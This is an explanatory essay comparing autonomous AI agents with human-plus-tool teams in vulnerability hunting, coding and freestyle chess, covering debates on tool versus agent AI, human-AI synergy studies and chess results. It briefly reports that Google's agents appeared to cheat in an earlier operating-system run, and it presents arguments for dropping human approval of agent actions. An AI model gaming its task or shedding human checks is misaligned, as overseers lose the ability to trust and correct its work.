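# Humans with Tools versus AI Working Alone in Software and Security Work

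## What is being compared, and what people predicted

Programmers and security specialists have used automatic tools for decades. The tools search programs for errors, while people choose where to point them, read the results and write the repairs. Large language models, AI systems trained on large amounts of text and code, can now do the people's part too. Measurement can partly settle whether such a system working alone does better than skilled people with good tools. Security work suits measurement well, since testers can often check a claimed flaw by running the program. The question also belongs to an older dispute about where AI is heading. In 2012, writers were already arguing over whether people with clever software would keep pace with systems that act on their own.

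### Three ways to search one library

A software library that opens image files might read a picture's width and height from the file, multiply them to work out how much memory to reserve, and reserve too little when the numbers are very large. The rest of the picture then overwrites neighbouring memory. An attacker can craft a file that uses this error to run code on a victim's computer. A software flaw that an attacker can use in this way is called a *vulnerability*.

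Two engineers could look for it with *narrow automation*, software that does one fixed kind of step. A *fuzzer* feeds the library many generated files and detects crashes. A *static analyser* checks the code for known error patterns without running it. The engineers choose which functions to examine, write the short program that connects the fuzzer to them, and then do the *triage*, deciding which of the reported flaws are real and which matter most. They write the repair themselves. Such a pair is a *human-plus-tool team*, in which people plan the work and make the decisions, and narrow automation does parts of the work.

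The same engineers might now use an *agent*, a language model that plans and takes steps with software tools in a loop. They ask it to read the image code and look for flaws, and it proposes five. They reject two, send it back to a file it skipped, and rewrite half of its repair. People who direct, correct or check a general AI system while it works are an *assisted team*.

*Autonomous AI* gets the library, a computer and an instruction, and completes the task with no human involvement until somebody checks the output. It may well run the same fuzzer and static analyser as the engineers, through its *scaffold*, the program around the model that gives it tools, memory and a division of labour. The main difference from the engineers is therefore who picks the next step, since the equipment is nearly the same.

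*The gap* is the performance of autonomous AI minus that of a human-plus-tool team on the same task and measure. The choice of opponent matters a good deal. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, point out in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) that fuzzers have been "superhuman" at detecting vulnerabilities for years, because they work at a scale people cannot match. They say the same of symbolic execution engines, programs that work out which inputs would drive code down a given path. Fuzzers could beat a person without tools long before language models arrived, so beating such a person is weak evidence about any newer system.

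Studies of assisted teams make yet another comparison. Suppose the two engineers find six flaws with their usual tools and nine with an agent's help. This is *augmentation*, meaning that the combination does better than the humans alone. *Synergy* is the stronger claim that the combination does better than both the humans alone and the AI alone, and establishing it requires running the agent alone as well. If the agent alone found three flaws, the team's nine would show synergy. If it found twelve, the engineers held it back, perhaps by discarding good leads, since a team can do worse than its better member when it cannot tell whose judgement to trust.

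### What a fair comparison holds fixed

The choice of measure can reverse a result. Suppose the library contains ten real flaws. The engineers report eight, of which six are real, and the agent reports forty, of which nine are real. *Precision*, the share of reported findings that are real, is 75% for the engineers and 22.5% for the agent. *Recall*, the share of the real flaws that each side finds, is 60% for the engineers and 90% for the agent. The agent is therefore 30 points ahead on recall but 52.5 points behind on precision.

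Which measure matters more depends on who is using the reports. If each report takes half a day to check, triage takes twenty days for the agent's nine flaws and four days for the engineers' six, so a volunteer who maintains the library might well prefer the engineers. An attacker needs only one way in and can try each candidate automatically, so false reports matter little to them. Recall is also hard to measure because it requires a count of all the flaws present, which nobody has for real code. Testers therefore either plant flaws themselves or just count the flaws found.

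A fair comparison also has to account for time and cost. Engineers new to the library may spend their first day learning how it works, so an eight-hour contest could favour the agent and a four-week contest the engineers. Repeated attempts also distort the comparison. If runs are independent, an agent that succeeds in one run out of ten will succeed at least once in twenty runs with probability 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. That 88% reflects a real ability if an automatic check, such as a reproducible crash, identifies the successful run. If a person has to read all twenty, the agent's costs should include that person's time.

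Google's demonstration of May 2026 shows how hard these costs can be to work out afterwards. The company reported that a team of agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92 in fees. In *Did Google's AI agents really build an operating system for $916?*, Rabanser, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2026) credited Google for publishing the cost and the token count, 2.6 billion. They also noticed that the prompt was many thousands of lines long, and that Google had added safeguards and started again after an earlier run in which the agents appeared to cheat. The final run may still have been autonomous in the strict sense, but Google did not define what counted as human intervention or report the number of retries, so the total cost of reaching that run is unknown.

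Both sides must also get the same task, including the same starting information. A tester who tells an agent which file contains a flaw but gives engineers the whole library has set two different tasks. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) draws on Firestone's distinction between performance and competence, under which a low score may reflect how the tester administered the task rather than a lack of ability. For example, an engineer can score badly because the contest interface is unfamiliar, or a model because its scaffold lacks a debugger.

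Published comparisons often leave out this information about the human participants. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023), a paper about tests of language understanding, concluded that claims of superhuman performance in its field were poorly supported. It asked testers to report how many people took part, what training and guidelines they received, and how their scores were combined, since comparing a model with an average person is different from comparing it with a majority vote. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capability, requires developers who use a human baseline to report any differences between the human and model tests, a rule that applies equally to security tests.

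### The case for people with tools

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made an early version of this case in a 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, an organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. His example, excerpted in the forum post *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was Google Maps, which scores possible routes, displays the best and leaves the driver free to ignore it. Such a tool calculates which action would maximise some quantity, given the data, and then summarises the calculation for a person. An agent makes the same calculation but carries out the action. Karnofsky thought programmers could separate the calculation from the step that follows it in nearly all modern software, and so could always choose to display the result rather than act on it. He argued that a general AI in tool mode could therefore be "extraordinarily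 useful" and far safer than an agent.

The separation is harder to make in the image library. To learn which repair works, a program has to compile it, run the tests, look at the failure and try again, so acting is already a large part of the calculation. *Tools want to become agents* raises another difficulty. If a tool is asked for the best plan within its owner's resources, the AI itself is one of those resources, so the best plan may well be to let it act. In his *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012), Eliezer Yudkowsky renamed the proposal a "planning Oracle", where an oracle is a system that only answers questions. The name fits because the machine still does the planning, even when it doesn't carry out the plan.

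Karnofsky's argument was about safety at least as much as performance. It would be weaker if a system restricted to giving advice found far fewer flaws than the same system allowed to act on its own, because choosing the safe mode would then mean missing many flaws. The argument has already done poorly as a forecast of what companies would choose to build. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, observes that AI laboratories are deliberately making agents because their users want them.

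In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) expected general intelligence to arrive as "comprehensive AI services", an expanding collection of systems that perform tasks for people. His account included agents from the beginning. In a passage that the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Comprehensive AI services* quotes, he describes agents as one class of product and denies that they are a "necessary engine of progress". In the case of the image library, one service might find flaws, another rank them and a third write repairs, with people deciding what to commission.

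A single open-ended agent that beat such a set of bounded services at equal cost would count against Drexler. This test is hard to apply, because a system like Google's operating-system scaffold, which had specialised roles and delegated work to subagents, could be described either as one agent or as a bundle of services. In a retrospective post, *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler wrote that his model still fitted "quite well" even though language models had diverged far from what he had anticipated.

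The most developed recent statement is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by Narayanan and Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They think it isn't useful to call AI more intelligent than a person who can use AI. They accept that people have important limits, especially speed, and that in chess a person working with a machine can hardly do better than defer to it. But they argue that few real tasks depend on rapid sequential calculation. Where one does, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers can build a narrow automatic tool for the fast part while people stay in charge of the whole system. In many other tasks, they argue, chance sets a minimum error rate, and trained people are already close to it. They therefore predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting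 geopolitical events or persuading people to act against their own interest.

The forecasting prediction and the broader claim need different evidence. The prediction concerns a human-plus-tool team, so a positive gap would refute it. The broader claim concerns a team assisted by AI, and it could still hold despite a large gap in software work, so long as people still added something to the agent's results. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor say that advances in AI can improve both sides of the comparison they propose. That is true of an assisted team, but it also makes the broader claim harder to test, because the human side gets a better AI every time the AI side does. The clearest evidence against the broader claim would be an assisted team that does no better than its own agent on ordinary work where speed is not the explanation.

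They base their view of how slowly AI spreads through the economy on other grounds, and they warn readers against revising it after a single new model. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, grants that the effects may come gradually at first, but says it doesn't follow that AI is normal. Narayanan would significantly change his assessment if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026, according to *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum.

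### The case for autonomy

The essayist Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argues that users of agents will outcompete users of tools. Part of his argument is Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If a human step takes a share *h* of the total time, speeding up everything else can make the process at most 1/*h* times faster. Gwern's example is a trading program whose human overseer accounts for half the delay, so speeding up the rest can at most double its speed.

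As an agent gets faster, human approval takes up a larger share of the total time. If an agent spends 36 hours on the image library and the engineers spend four hours approving its steps, dropping the approval saves a tenth of the time. If a better agent needs only 36 minutes, dropping the same four hours makes the job more than seven times faster. Gwern concludes that replacing the human may be worthwhile even when the AI is worse in many other respects.

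He also argues that acting makes a system better at thinking. An agent can choose which data to examine, how long to compute and what to try next. The Go program AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves in human games, which brought it to professional level. It became superhuman only by playing against itself and reaching positions that don't appear in recorded human games. Similarly, a bug-finding agent can read a crash, guess at the cause and write a new test for that guess.

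Gwern also offers what he calls a trivial proof. An agent can always refrain from acting and so reduce itself to a tool, so the best agent is at least as good as the best tool, provided it has enough data to learn when action does not help. This works for comparing two machines, but it does not settle how an agent compares with engineers using a tool. The engineers also act, by choosing the next test, and they bring knowledge the agent may lack, so the agent cannot reproduce what the team does just by refraining from action.

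Narayanan and Kapoor agree with the other camp that requiring a person to approve every action usually either leads the person to approve without really checking or loses out to a less safe competitor. They favor lighter controls, such as audits, monitoring, and access rules that give a system only the permissions it needs. In terms of Amdahl's law, these controls reduce *h*, but not to zero. Whether they are enough is disputed. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects the thesis that control can contain the risk without alignment, that is, without systems whose aims match those of their developers or users.

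Gwern expects agents to prevail "unless they're considerably worse". A clearly negative gap at equal cost on work that people pay for would therefore count against him. So would synergy that persists as models improve, because buyers would then have a reason to keep the slow human step. Both sides usually cite chess, but it can't settle the disagreement because Gwern treats it as the pattern other fields will follow, while Narayanan and Kapoor treat it as the exception.

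### What depends on the answer

Much of AI research is itself software work. Many people who work on AI expect AI systems to automate most of the labour of building better AI systems within a few years, creating a feedback loop that dramatically speeds up progress (Williams, 2026, *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*). If people with narrow tools can match autonomous AI at this work, the loop still moves at the pace of human labour. If they cannot, the researchers themselves limit how much the work can speed up, as Amdahl's law describes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the decisive bottlenecks lie outside the AI system, so a better technical design cannot remove them. However, in *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defends their framework only "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as self-improving AI.

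The stake in computer security is how much time, money and skill an attack takes. *Is AI moving too quickly for cybersecurity?* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) argues that a great deal of old, insecure code was safe only because finding its flaws was slow and expensive and required skilled hackers, and that Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic, removed that protection. Repair has not sped up to match. In *Anthropic Mythos reveals security gap* (Fortune, 2026), Tal Kollender, a former hacker who founded the security company Remedio, calls a tool that finds flaws faster than anyone can fix them an "incredibly expensive alarm". Kapoor and Narayanan are somewhat reassured by the history of fuzzers, which became core defensive tools because defenders had the same access to them as attackers and knew their own systems better. But they concede that an attacker can do harm without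 waiting for the slow organisational changes that hold back everyone else's use of AI.

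## When a team beats its best member

Suppose the agent working on the image library has listed forty suspected flaws and marked each one real or false. An engineer could change the marks that look wrong to her, which helps only if she corrects more than she spoils. She could also search the code herself and add any flaws she finds, which cannot make the list less complete. Most experiments on human-AI teams have studied people correcting an AI's answers, where people can easily make the results worse.

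### Correcting an AI's answers

Say the AI is right with probability *a*. The engineer wrongly changes a share *o* of its right answers and corrects a share *c* of its wrong ones. The team ends up right if the AI was right and she left the answer alone, or if the AI was wrong and she fixed it:

team's accuracy = *a*(1 − *o*) + (1 − *a*)*c*

The AI alone scores *a*, so the team beats it only if

(1 − *a*)*c* > *a* · *o*

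The left side is the share of all answers that she repairs, and the right side is the share that she spoils.

An engineer who wrongly changes only one in fifty of an AI's right answers (*o* = 0.02) can still make the results worse. If the AI is right 80% of the time, she has to correct more than 8% of its mistakes (*c* > 0.08) to improve on it. At 95%, she has to correct more than 38%. Above about 98%, the AI does better without her even if she corrects every mistake. At 99%, for example, it makes 100 mistakes in 10,000 answers, while she wrongly changes 198 of the 9,900 right ones.

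In practice, *o* and *c* would probably change as the AI improved. People may learn to leave a good AI's answers alone, which would lower *o*, but the remaining mistakes may be the hard ones, which would lower *c*.

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, proved a more general version of this condition and examined it in seven sets of clinical data. In each study, doctors made a diagnosis, saw an AI's diagnosis and then gave a final answer. The final answers beat both the doctors alone and the AI alone in three of the seven. The published counts are detailed enough to work out *o* and *c*, here for one failure and one success:

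| Study | Doctors alone | AI alone | Team | *o* | *c* | *c* needed to beat the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 0.20 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| Colorectal endoscopy | 77% | 73% | 80% | 0.055 | 0.42 | 0.15 |

The endoscopists caught a smaller share of the AI's mistakes than the radiologists did. Their team still did better because they changed far fewer of its correct answers to wrong ones.

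Campagner and colleagues attribute the failures to a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI leads people to correct it less. Almost the opposite seems to have happened in the knee study, which used a simulated AI. Radiologists kept their wrong answer in 238 of the 284 cases where the AI was right, but switched to the AI's wrong answer in only 21 of the 223 cases where they had been right. They mostly lost accuracy by trusting the AI too little, and doctors in the other three failures also kept their wrong answers more often than they adopted the AI's right ones. In 95% of the knee cases, the radiologist, the AI or both started with the right answer, so a team that always knew which to believe would have scored far above 77%.

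### Pooling two searches

The arithmetic is kinder when two searchers look for flaws separately and combine their finds. If they find shares *r*₁ and *r*₂ of the real flaws, then

pooled recall = *r*₁ + *r*₂ − overlap

where the overlap is the share of real flaws that both of them find. The overlap can't be larger than the smaller of the two recalls, so pooled recall never falls below that of the better searcher. A second searcher costs money and adds false reports, but does not lower recall.

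In the image library, which contained ten real flaws, the engineers found six and the agent found nine. Both found five or six of the same flaws, so together they found either all ten or only the nine that the agent found alone. If the searches were statistically independent, they would on average have 5.4 flaws in common and find 9.6 together. The engineers' value to the team therefore depends much less on how many flaws they find than on whether they find the one that the agent misses. Learning that requires running both searches on the same code, as researchers have done with a fuzzer and a language model on Chrome's JavaScript engine.

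Pooling two searchers' findings can't recover a flaw that both miss. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), language models reviewed material with planted errors, and two reviewers together found only 56.7% of them.

The formula also assumes that neither search changes the other. An engineer who reads the agent's list before she starts may look where the agent looked. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), a test of code-reviewing agents, cites a controlled study in which AI reviews redirected expert developers' attention and led them to find more minor issues, but did not increase the number of serious issues they found.

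If no automatic check can sort the pooled reports, an engineer has to triage them and may reject reports of real flaws. The team takes the same risk when a person corrects an AI's answers.

### Experiments with people alone, AI alone and both

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, gathered experiments that compared people alone, the AI alone, and the two together. They began with 5,126 papers and kept 74, published between January 2020 and June 2023. These contained 106 experiments and gave 370 effect sizes, each a measured difference between a team and its members.

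The experiments scored performance in different ways, so the three researchers converted every result to *Hedges' g*. This is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the individual scores, with a correction for small samples. The standard deviation measures how widely the scores spread. If it is 10 percentage points, a *g* of −0.23 means a loss of 2.3 points.

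The −0.23 is the average difference between each team and whichever of its members did better alone (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). Compared with the people alone, the teams gained 0.64. On average, then, the experiments showed augmentation but no synergy. The word "augmentation" came from a referee, according to the *Peer Review Information* file that Nature Human Behaviour published on the paper. The researchers had been calling it "weak synergy", and the referee objected that the AI typically gains nothing from such a team and that people get the same sort of help from Word or Photoshop.

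The result depended on the kind of task. When people chose among fixed options, teams did worse than their better member, with an average effect size of -0.27. When people created something open-ended, such as a text or an image, teams did better, with an average of 0.19. That gain is uncertain because it rests on only 34 effect sizes and its interval includes zero, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that creative work is easier to divide, because the person can supply an idea and the AI can fill in routine detail. In software, writing a repair resembles creative work, while deciding whether a reported flaw is real is a choice between fixed options.

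Whether the people or the AI did better alone made an even larger difference. The team beat both by 0.46 when the people were better, but fell 0.54 short of the AI when the AI was better.

In one of the included experiments, by Cabrera, Perer and Hong, the team beat its best member on one task but not on the other, with equally accurate AI systems. On fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55% and the team 69%. On photographs of birds, the AI alone was also right 73% of the time, but people alone were right 81% of the time and the team 90%. The formula for correcting an AI's answers implies that people corrected at least 63% of the AI's mistakes about birds and changed at least 5% of its right answers about hotels to wrong ones.

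Malone's explanation, in MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, is that people who are better at a task are probably also better at knowing when to trust the AI. The experiments did not test this directly. The person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems, so there is little evidence about teams where the AI decides when to ask for help.

The AI systems in these studies are now out of date. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, recorded how each of the same 74 studies was set up. For 283 of the 370 effect sizes, the system offered the person one specific solution. For only two did it carry out its solution unless the person vetoed it. Every experiment took place in a laboratory or online. An engineer who supervises an agent for a day, while it runs tests and revises its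 guesses, is doing a very different job from someone who accepts or rejects a label on a photograph.

### Whether people learn when to trust the AI

Berger and colleagues also think the average is too pessimistic about people. In a typical study, participants completed about 30 trials in a single session, with no practice, and never learned which answers had been correct. They therefore had little chance to discover where the AI was weak, which could have helped them raise *c* or lower *o*. Only 10 of the 74 studies gave feedback on outcomes, and only three of those reported how people's use of the AI changed over time.

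The average synergy was −0.17 in the studies without feedback and +0.12 in those with it, though neither estimate was clearly different from zero. The difference was larger when the AI explained its answers, with an average of −0.31 without feedback and +0.30 with it. An explanation may make a wrong answer more persuasive unless people can check afterwards whether the answer was right. These opposite results could partly explain why Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall effect of explanations on synergy.

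This is a reasonable objection to treating −0.23 as a fixed fact about human-AI teams, but the evidence for it is limited. The favourable result for explanations with feedback rests on 24 effect sizes, and its interval includes zero. None of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so those that gave it may have differed from the others in other ways. Berger and colleagues call for experiments to settle the question.

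Engineers get uneven feedback in security work. An engineer who accepts a report can learn within minutes that the agent was right by reproducing the crash. If she rejects a report of a real flaw, she may hear nothing until an attacker finds it. She could therefore become good at spotting the agent's false alarms while learning very little about the real flaws she rejects.

### Generative AI, coding and hacking

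In *AutoAnalysis* (October 2026), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone followed up their 2024 analysis with one restricted to generative AI, which produces text, code or images. They had AI agents find the studies and extract the results, yielding 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. Teams again beat people alone, by 0.53, and again fell short of their better member, by 0.35, or by 0.20 without eight outlying experiments.

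Only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes came from experiments that also tested AI working alone. Most researchers still study whether AI helps people, so it remains unclear whether people help the AI. Teams did better when people and AI handled different parts of the work, but only three experiments in the 2024 analysis had planned that division in advance. The analysis included only peer-reviewed papers, so many of the models in it are probably well behind those in use at the end of 2026.

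Individual experiments do find synergy. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people working with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, outperformed GPT-4o alone. They also improved on questions GPT-4o could not solve alone, so they were not just copying its answers.

*CentaurEval* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2025) compared people programming without AI, people programming with AI, and AI working alone. The 45 participants were students and recent graduates who regularly used coding agents. Each did two tasks in an ordinary programming environment and two with GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. They passed 18.9% of the tasks without AI and 31.1% with it. Copilot working alone, with a Claude model from mid-2025, passed 0.7%, about 18 points lower than people without AI.

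The design made a negative gap very likely. Luo and colleagues accepted a type of task only if the baseline agent passed at most 5% of its versions and other leading models at most 10%. To keep pass rates that low, they added features that confused the models of the time, such as vague requirements, diagrams and poorly documented old code. When *a* is close to zero, a person can hardly make the result worse, so almost any contribution beats the AI. The 12 points that people gained from having the assistant are more informative. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that a better model may solve such tasks alone, making collaboration unnecessary.

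Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, compared autonomous agents with AI-assisted teams at a 24-hour university hacking contest. The organisers wrote 17 new challenges, and players solved each one by recovering a hidden piece of text called a flag. Forty-one of the 95 contestants joined the study and used an AI assistant that offered the same models as the agents. The best agent scored 4,900 of 7,700 points in about four hours of running time, which would have put it second among the human teams. Tang and colleagues attribute much of the teams' difficulty to poor instructions and missing context, which the agents avoided by writing their own prompts. However, many of the contestants were beginners, and 17 of the 41 participants had never entered such a contest.

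The agent's developers then returned to the five challenges it had failed, watched it work and stepped in when it got stuck. It solved two more and reached 5,700 points, ahead of every human team. In one, the agent had been trying to run a program that needed a graphical display, on a machine without one. A person told it to analyse the code instead, supplied a password list that a firewall had blocked, and later suggested that it inspect more of the program.

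The result suggests synergy, but the comparison is incomplete because the agent never got the same extra attempts without help. Some of the 800 points may have come from simply trying again. The contest also had no separate group of people working without AI. Supplying the blocked file removed an obstacle that a better scaffold might also remove, whereas the advice to change approach drew on the person's experience. Because only a correct flag earns points, this kind of help could raise the agent's score but not lower it. An engineer who overrules an agent's verdicts, by contrast, can make the results worse.

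### What the averages leave out

The overall average depends heavily on which tasks researchers chose. In the 2024 analysis, if people were better alone on 31% of tasks and the AI was better on 69%, the average would be roughly the reported −0.23, since 0.31 × 0.46 − 0.69 × 0.54 = −0.23. With the proportions reversed, it would be about +0.15, even if no team performed differently. Vaccaro and colleagues estimated that 97.7% of the variation in their synergy results came from something other than sampling error. Someone deciding whether an engineer should check an agent's repairs therefore needs an experiment on checking repairs, with current agents and engineers of similar skill.

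A single job also mixes several kinds of task. A person may add new findings during the search, discard good ones during triage and improve the repair. The person's average effect over the whole job could then be near zero, even though the team would do better if the person skipped triage. The 2024 analysis also required scores for the person and the AI each working alone, so it would leave out any tasks that neither can do without the other.

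Average accuracy also counts all errors equally. A referee for Nature Human Behaviour objected that people supervise AI in high-stakes work mainly to prevent rare disasters, and that an error rate of 1% or even 0.1% can cripple a software system. In response, the researchers recommended measures that weight each kind of error by the harm it is expected to cause.

The earlier conclusion about the 99% accurate AI can reverse if some errors cost more than others. Suppose the engineer again spoils 2% of its right answers but now catches half of its mistakes. In 10,000 answers she adds 198 errors and removes 50, so accuracy falls. Before counting her pay, she is still worth having if an error she removes costs on average more than about four times as much as one she adds. That is quite plausible in triage if she mostly errs by keeping false reports, which waste half a day each, and the mistakes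 she catches are exploitable flaws that the agent had dismissed. If she also dismisses real flaws that the agent had marked correctly, she can easily do more harm than good.

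## Chess, from human-guided engines to drawn world finals

Since the 1990s, chess players have had to decide when to overrule a computer, and their results are easy to score. An *engine* is a program that searches through moves and estimates how good each resulting position is. A player who consults an engine before choosing a move forms a human-plus-tool team with it, while an engine whose choices are played directly is autonomous. A match between such a team and an autonomous engine on equally fast computers would directly measure the difference in strength, but organisers have come close to this only a few times.

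### From León to the freestyle tournaments

In 1997 Garry Kasparov, the world champion, lost a match to IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue. A year later, in León, Spain, he and Veselin Topalov of Bulgaria played a six-game match, each with a PC beside him. They had 60 minutes a game and could search a database of past games only in the third and fourth games, according to History of Information's *The First "Advanced" or "Freestyle" or "Centaur" Human & Computer Chess Event*. The match ended 3–3. Kasparov recalled in a 2010 essay for The New York Review of Books that he had beaten Topalov 4–0 at rapid chess without computers a month before León. He thought the machines had cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics. No engine played alone in León, so the match could not show whether either man chose better moves than his program would have.

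Engines did play alone in the "freestyle" tournaments that began in 2005 on Playchess, a server run by the German company ChessBase. Entrants could use any help, including other people and several computers at once. The PAL Group of Abu Dhabi sponsored eight of these tournaments, called the PAL/CSS events, between 2005 and 2008. Players usually had an hour per game plus 15 seconds per move.

The favourites in the first event were grandmasters with good computers and Hydra, a machine built specially for chess. ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005) reported that two Hydra machines, with 16 and 32 processors, were eliminated before the quarter-finals. The winning team, ZackS, turned out to be two amateurs from New Hampshire, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, with three ordinary computers. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament*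 (2005) gave their ratings as 1685 and 1398, about 1,000 points below some of the grandmasters they faced. In the final they beat the Russian grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov, who had help from a strong colleague and computers, by 2.5 to 1.5.

Kasparov concluded from this that a weak human with a machine and a better process was superior to a strong computer alone and, more remarkably, to a strong human with a machine and an inferior process. People have often repeated this general lesson, but it rests on one tournament and a four-game final that ZackS won by a single point.

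The team's later results support a more modest version. *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament* (Nickel, 2007) includes a rating list of 118 freestyle players and teams, with ZackS in 33rd place after scoring 57.7% of the points in 65 games. According to ChessBase, Cramton also reached the final of the last event, in April 2008, under another name. Two low-rated players could therefore hold their own among masters for three years, but their process did not keep them at the top. They were also stronger than their ratings suggest. Stephen had already tested the opening of the decisive game against Dobrov in hundreds of games on the server.

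Engines playing alone improved quickly. One of them, entered as Vvarkey, won the preliminary stage of the second event in 2006. At the sixth event, in June 2007, about half of the 112 entrants let an engine play automatically. Nickel (2007) reported in *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* that the engine Rybka, running alone on 32 processors, came first. Five of the ten qualifiers for the final were engines alone, and none of the ten was a grandmaster.

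Human-plus-tool teams then took the leading places in the final, and the 32-processor machine came sixth. Even this result is not a clean comparison of teams with engines, because the fourth-placed team left its engine to play alone in seven of its nine games. From the seventh event onwards, the organisers required everyone to enter moves by hand, after automatic play had caused crashes and disconnections. This made it harder to tell a team from a person copying out an engine's moves.

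No engine won a final on its own in the first seven events. In *Freestyle*, Nickel (2008), a correspondence grandmaster who reported on the series, listed what the winners had in common. All had strong hardware, good collections of prepared openings and advanced knowledge of engines, but only three of the seven winning entries included a master or grandmaster. He didn't list what the losers had, so his list can't show which of these advantages decided the events.

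### What the people did

Cramton and Stephen described their method in *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). They usually picked no more than three candidate moves, either from experience or because several engines agreed on them. Each man then examined different continuations, and they compared the evaluations of two engines, Shredder and Fritz. They sometimes overruled both. On move 23 of the decisive game, almost every engine recommended a small pawn move. They moved their queen instead, because Dobrov would then have to put his own queen on a poor square before he could advance his central pawns.

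A person could also steer the opening. Engines begin a game from an *opening book*, a store of prepared moves that they play without calculating. In the 2007 final, a team called Flyingfatman followed a known line against the 32-processor machine until move 21, when it played a fairly new move that was not in the machine's book. The engine kept playing quickly. Three moves later the team moved a bishop, starting an attack that worked only because of a sacrifice on move 30. The sacrifice was still beyond the engine's *horizon*, the depth to which it had searched, and by the time the search reached it, the engine's position was lost.

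Humans could contribute in a third way, by directing the engines' search. *The Freestyle Battle 2014* (Nickel, 2014) describes a game in which the German player Erdogan Günes had a winning queen check. Several engines scored it as a draw, and after three and a half minutes Günes trusted them and chose an equal endgame instead. In later tests, the engine Houdini took 80 minutes to give a first faint sign that the check might be better, and Stockfish took three minutes. When the tester entered the check and the obvious moves after it, Stockfish found the key sacrifice in about half a minute. A player who suspected the move could therefore have saved the engine most of its search time.

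These contributions take time. An engine playing alone calculates continuously, even during its opponent's turn, whereas people have to read the output, discuss it and enter a move. They also misread evaluations and misclick. ZackS once had an opponent in serious trouble and short of time, but argued about how to continue, missed the best move and lost the advantage.

### Judging the moves instead of the results

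Tournament results depend on pairings, opening surprises and broken connections. Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, therefore examined the moves themselves. For *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* (2013), he had Stockfish 4, then a new engine, re-analyse the games. He compared 850 performances from the freestyle events with 849 by engines alone from the same years, counting only performances of at least 100 moves. Half of the engine performances came from international computer championships and half from CEGT, which runs long matches between engines.

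He scored each performance in three ways:

- *Move-matching* is the percentage of moves that agree with Stockfish's first choice.
- *Raw error* is the average amount by which a move worsens the player's position, in Stockfish's judgement. Regan left out positions in which one side was already more than three pawns ahead.
- *Scaled error* adjusts the same figure for how unbalanced the position is, because players make larger errors when one side already stands better.

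The two groups were nearly equal in size, so each should take about 50 of the top 100 places if they played equally well. Freestyle entrants took 85 of the top 100 places on move-matching, but slightly fewer than half on both error measures.

The two results can both be right. Many positions offer several moves of almost equal value, and choosing the one Stockfish prefers raises the matching score but hardly reduces the error. Freestyle teams often compared several engines, and a move that several engines agree on is probably more likely to be another engine's first choice. Error is closer to what matters in a game, and adding people brought no visible advantage on that measure. However, Regan's rankings compare only the best performances in each group, so comparing averages could give a different result.

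Regan had first run the study with Rybka 3 as the judge. Many freestyle teams had played with older versions of Rybka, which may have biased the judge in their favour. Switching to Stockfish 4 reduced that problem, since only a distant ancestor of it existed when the teams played. Stockfish 4 rarely spent more than 20 seconds on a move, far less than the players had. Regan argued that it could still tell better play from worse, just as a net can show which of two bodies of water is more densely filled with particles even if most of them slip through the mesh.

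Two other features of the data could hide a human contribution. The CEGT engines had the lowest error, but in the matches Regan highlighted they had two hours for their first 40 moves, more time than the freestyle players had. Regan also counted all the PAL/CSS events as freestyle, including games by the many entrants who let an engine play by itself, which would make the two groups look more alike.

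### Teams against engines in 2014

The Freestyle Battle of 2014 came closer to measuring the gap. Thirty invited players played 29 rounds, choosing before each game whether to team up with their engines or let an engine play alone. After 18 rounds, Nickel counted 96 games between teams and engines playing alone. The teams had won 24, drawn 59 and lost 13, earning 55.7% of the points.

Chess ratings allow a conversion from percentages into strength. In the Elo system, a player rated *d* points below an opponent has an expected score per game of

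*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^(*d*/400))

where a win counts as one and a draw as a half. A score of 55.7% corresponds to an advantage of about 40 rating points.

Part of that advantage came from the draw for colours, which gave the teams White, and so the first move, in 54 of the 96 games. They scored 65% with White and 44% with Black, so with equal numbers of each they would have scored about 54.4%, an advantage of about 30 rating points. If the games were independent, the 95% confidence interval for that adjusted score runs from roughly 49% to 60%. The people probably helped a little, but chance could account for the whole of that remaining advantage.

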